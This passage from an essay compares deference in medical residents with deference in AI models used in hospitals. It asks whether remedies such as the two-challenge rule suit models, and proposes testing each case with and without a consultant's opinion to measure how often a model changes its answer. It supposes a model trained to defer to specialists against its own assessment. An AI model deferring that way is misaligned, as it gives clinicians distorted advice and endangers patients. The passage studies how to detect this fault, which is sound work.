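If fear and ambition play no part in a model's deference, remedies cannot work on it by reducing them. A surgeon's warmth may reassure a resident who worries about a reference, but a model can respond to it only as more text. None of these studies tested the two-challenge rule or CUS on a model. Requiring a model to state a disagreement twice might still be useful, because the doctor may miss the first statement.

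Residents also differ from one another and change with experience, while copies of a model share the same disposition. A nurse may stop speaking up to a dismissive surgeon, but a model normally starts each conversation afresh, so a consultant's bad temper in one conversation doesn't make it less likely to object in the next. But if training has taught the model to defer to specialists, it will do so in every hospital that uses it, and the opinions of three copies will be less independent than those of three colleagues.

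That uniformity makes the fault easier to find. A hospital can give a model each case twice, with and without the consultant's opinion, and count how often the answer changes and how often it improves. The same test would not work on a resident, who would remember the case.
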